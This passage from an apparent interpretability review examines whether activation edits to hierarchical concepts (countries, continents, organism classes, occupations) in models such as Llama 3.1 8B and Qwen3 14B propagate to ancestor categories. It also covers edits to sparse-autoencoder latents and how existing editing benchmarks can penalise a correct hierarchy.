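Edit success depends partly on the prompt. The main experiments used a multiple-choice format, but the researchers also tried a shorter one with a few examples, such as "Osaka is part of Japan", followed by an unfinished sentence. With the shorter prompt, average edit success on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 56 to 80 per cent. In Qwen3 14B, even the averaging baseline succeeded for 54 per cent of organisms, up from 15 per cent.

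The choice of new parent also matters. In a separate test on 50 organisms, edits in Qwen3 14B succeeded 82 per cent of the time when the new group belonged to the same class, as when a carnivore becomes a primate and remains a mammal, but only 2 per cent of the time when it belonged to a different class. An average over many kinds of swap hides this difference. So the 12 per cent figure is good evidence that being able to decode a hierarchy doesn't guarantee being able to control the model through it, but it doesn't rule out that Qwen3 14B uses the hierarchy.

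### Whether the ancestors follow

A stronger test than checking whether one answer changes from Japan to France is to edit the direct parent and then ask about the ancestors above it. If the model uses the hierarchy, changing Tokyo's country to France should also change its region to Western Europe and its continent to Europe, while changing its country to China should leave it in Eastern Asia and Asia. A change in the country answer alone could mean only that the edit made the word "France" more likely.

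Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent, then asked the model separately about the country, the region and the continent, with worked examples in each prompt to show which level they wanted. An edit counted as successful if the new label scored above the old one where the answer should change, or if the shared label remained the top answer where it should stay the same. The table gives the success rates for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B, with Tokyo as an example.

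| New country for Tokyo | Method | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | LHE | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| | Averaging | 29% changed | 87% kept | 87% kept |
| Turkey | LHE | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| | Averaging | 12% changed | 31% changed | 86% kept |
| France | LHE | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |
| | Averaging | 12% changed | 28% changed | 35% changed |

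The averaging baseline has the best preservation rates because its edits are weak. An edit that did nothing would preserve every answer the model already had right. Without an edit, preservation rates ranged from 59 to 100 per cent across the models and domains, while change rates were near zero in most cases and never above 23 per cent, so a preservation rate means little unless the direct parent also changes. Averaged over domains and levels, LHE made 30 to 45 per cent of the required changes, depending on the model, compared with 20 to 26 per cent for averaging.

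These rates don't show how often a whole path came out right, but they do limit it. When the new country was in the same region, the country changed in 42 per cent of cases and the region was lost in only 15 per cent. So at least 27 per cent of places changed country and kept their region, which is at least 64 per cent of those that changed country. Failed edits therefore don't explain all the cases where the region was preserved. For moves to another continent, at most 30 per cent of places can have changed at all three levels.

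The best result is for organisms in Llama 3.1 8B. When the new group belonged to a different class, the group changed for 84 per cent of organisms and the class for 98 per cent, so both changed for at least 82 per cent. The test covered only 55 organisms and two levels of the hierarchy.

In the location results, the continent changed more often than the country. At least 33 per cent of places moved to the new continent but not the new country. For example, the model ranked Europe above Asia but still ranked Japan above France. The pattern was stronger for people. When the new occupation belonged to a different broad category, Llama 3.1 8B changed the category for 71 per cent of people but the occupation for only 4 per cent. Where only the category changed, the model can't have inferred it from the new occupation, because it hadn't changed to that occupation.

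A likely explanation is that the direction for France contains a component common to European countries, much as the bird vector contains the animal vector in Park and colleagues' geometry. Adding the France direction would then push Tokyo towards Europe even when it is too weak to replace Japan with France. The representation would still be hierarchical, but the model would not be finding the continent by first finding the country. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the effect passes through each level in turn.

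When an edit failed on Llama 3.1 8B, the original label was still the top answer 83 per cent of the time. For example, editing Tokyo towards France left Japan as the top answer. One direction may not work equally well for every city. For similar reasons, Hu and colleagues describe steering with a single vector as a useful approximation.

### Other ways to get consistent ancestors

The edit might change which city the model represents. If it made "Tokyo" look like Paris to the later layers, the model would answer France, Western Europe and Europe even if it had memorised three separate facts about Paris. The results by layer make this a serious possibility. On Llama 3.1 8B, editing only layers 1 to 10 succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for layers 12 to 21 and 0.2 per cent for layers 21 to 30. Early edits happen before the model has finished processing the name. The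 late edits may fail because the information has already moved to other tokens, as Sakata and colleagues suggest. We could test whether the edit changes the city by asking about Tokyo's population or famous buildings afterwards. Those answers should stay the same if the model still represents the city as Tokyo.

Editing every layer may also produce an activation that no real text would produce, because later layers inherit the earlier edits, and each edit is about 12 per cent as long as the activation if the directions for Japan and France are perpendicular. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for editing facts about cities and other entities, avoids artificial values by using interchange interventions, which copy part of an activation from one prompt into another. For LHE, we could replace Tokyo's activation with a real French city's, but only in the 160 dimensions of the inverse map.

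Associations between place names are another possible cause. "France" and "Europe" appear together so often that a direction for one may raise the probability of the other, as the co-occurrence baseline would predict. Cyprus would make a good test because it is in Western Asia in the location data but belongs to the European Union. If the unedited model also places Cyprus in Western Asia, changing Tokyo's parent to Cyprus should leave Tokyo in Asia. If the edited model places Tokyo in Europe instead, that would suggest the edit works through associations.

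Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, ran a similar test on categories. They asked models questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. The property is invented, so the answer has to come from the relation between the two concepts. They then trained a method to find the part of the activation that records whether the second concept is a kind of the first. When they copied this part from one prompt to another, Gemma 2 9B's answer matched the copied relation 85 per cent of the time on held-out pairs, against about 50 per cent by chance.

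They next tested pairs where category and similarity disagree. For instance, in similarity scores based on human judgements, a bee is closer to "bird" than a penguin is. The rate fell to 67 per cent on such pairs, but only from 90 to 85 per cent with a similarity measure based on text. A part of the activation that recorded only similarity should have scored below 50 per cent on these pairs, so the model uses category membership, but mixed with similarity. As a control, the researchers retrained the method to produce the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no", and it always did worse.

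Filtering the test items prevents false successes in which the model already preferred the new parent before the edit. The low change rates without an edit confirm that this was rare. Edits succeeded slightly more often when the child and the new parent were popular on Wikipedia, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.22, so the results may be somewhat worse for obscure items.

The worked examples in the prompt could also affect the results, because they come from the ordinary hierarchy. Sobotka and colleagues found that when a prompt implied a different taxonomy from the one a model had learned in training, the model followed the prompt. Repeating the edits with different examples, or with none, would show how much of the consistency comes from the prompt.

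### Editing latents

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, combined probing with edits to SAE latents. They put pairs of words from WordNet into sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal", then trained a linear probe to tell apart five kinds of pair, including hypernymy (the more general word) and hyponymy (the more specific one). In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe correctly classified 75 per cent of hypernym pairs and 84 per cent of hyponym pairs.

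For each relation, they selected the 256 latents with the largest weights in a probe on the SAE's latents. They tested whether these latents were sufficient by adding them to unrelated pairs, and whether they were necessary by setting them to zero in related pairs.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Unrelated pairs that switched to the relation (net) | Related pairs that lost the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 69% | 35% |
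| Hyponymy | 75% | 41% |

Random latents had less than a tenth of the effect. Diera and Scherp suggest that the model stores hypernymy redundantly, which would explain why it is easy to add and hard to remove.

However, the labels in this experiment come from the probe, not from the model's output, as Diera and Scherp acknowledge. If latent $i$ has activation strength $f_i$ and the probe gives it weight $w_i$, setting the latent to zero changes the probe's score by exactly $-w_i f_i$. Latents chosen for their large weights will therefore tend to have large effects, whatever the model does with them, and random latents will tend to have small ones. A large effect isn't guaranteed, since the same procedure switched the labels of at most 9 per cent of unrelated pairs in GPT-2. But the experiment only gives evidence about where the relation can be decoded and doesn't test whether the model uses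 it.

Diera and Scherp also swapped the two words in each pair and reversed the label. The probe's accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 88 to 81 per cent for hypernymy and from 89 to 65 per cent for hyponymy, so it relied partly on something other than the direction of the relation. The paper's examples are inconsistent about which word order counts as hypernymy, so the difference between the two relations is hard to interpret.

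Shen and colleagues measured how editing latents changes the output of Gemma 2 2B. They found the main latent for each first letter and either added or removed it on 416 new prompts. Removing a latent from their graph-based SAE lowered the correct letter's score by 3.91 logits (the model's raw scores before conversion to probabilities), compared with 3.23 for a standard SAE. Random directions and unrelated latents changed the score by at most 0.14, so these latents clearly affect the output. But the test covers only spelling and edits latents one at a time, so it can't show whether the edges between parent and child latents also affect the output.

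The usual tests of edited facts can penalise a correct hierarchy. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) swapped latents between 40 cities and counted a country edit as correct if the country changed and the continent stayed the same. Under this rule, an edit that moves Toronto to Japan is correct only if the model still places Toronto in North America. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also treats country and continent as separate variables. Such tests reward a method for separating facts that a hierarchy would link. There is no conflict when both countries are on the same continent, so researchers should report those swaps separately.

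Testing an edge between two latents requires editing one of them and asking the model about both concepts. In the earlier example, the activation for a bird token is $a + b$, where $a$ is the animal direction and $b$ is specific to birds. If the SAE has separate latents for the two, removing the bird latent leaves $a$, and the model should still treat an owl as an animal. If the bird latent has absorbed the animal direction, removing that latent also removes $a$, and the model may no longer treat the owl as an animal. Replacing the bird latent with a fish latent that has absorbed the same direction would hide the problem, because the fish latent adds $a$ back. Researchers should therefore try both removing and replacing the child latent.
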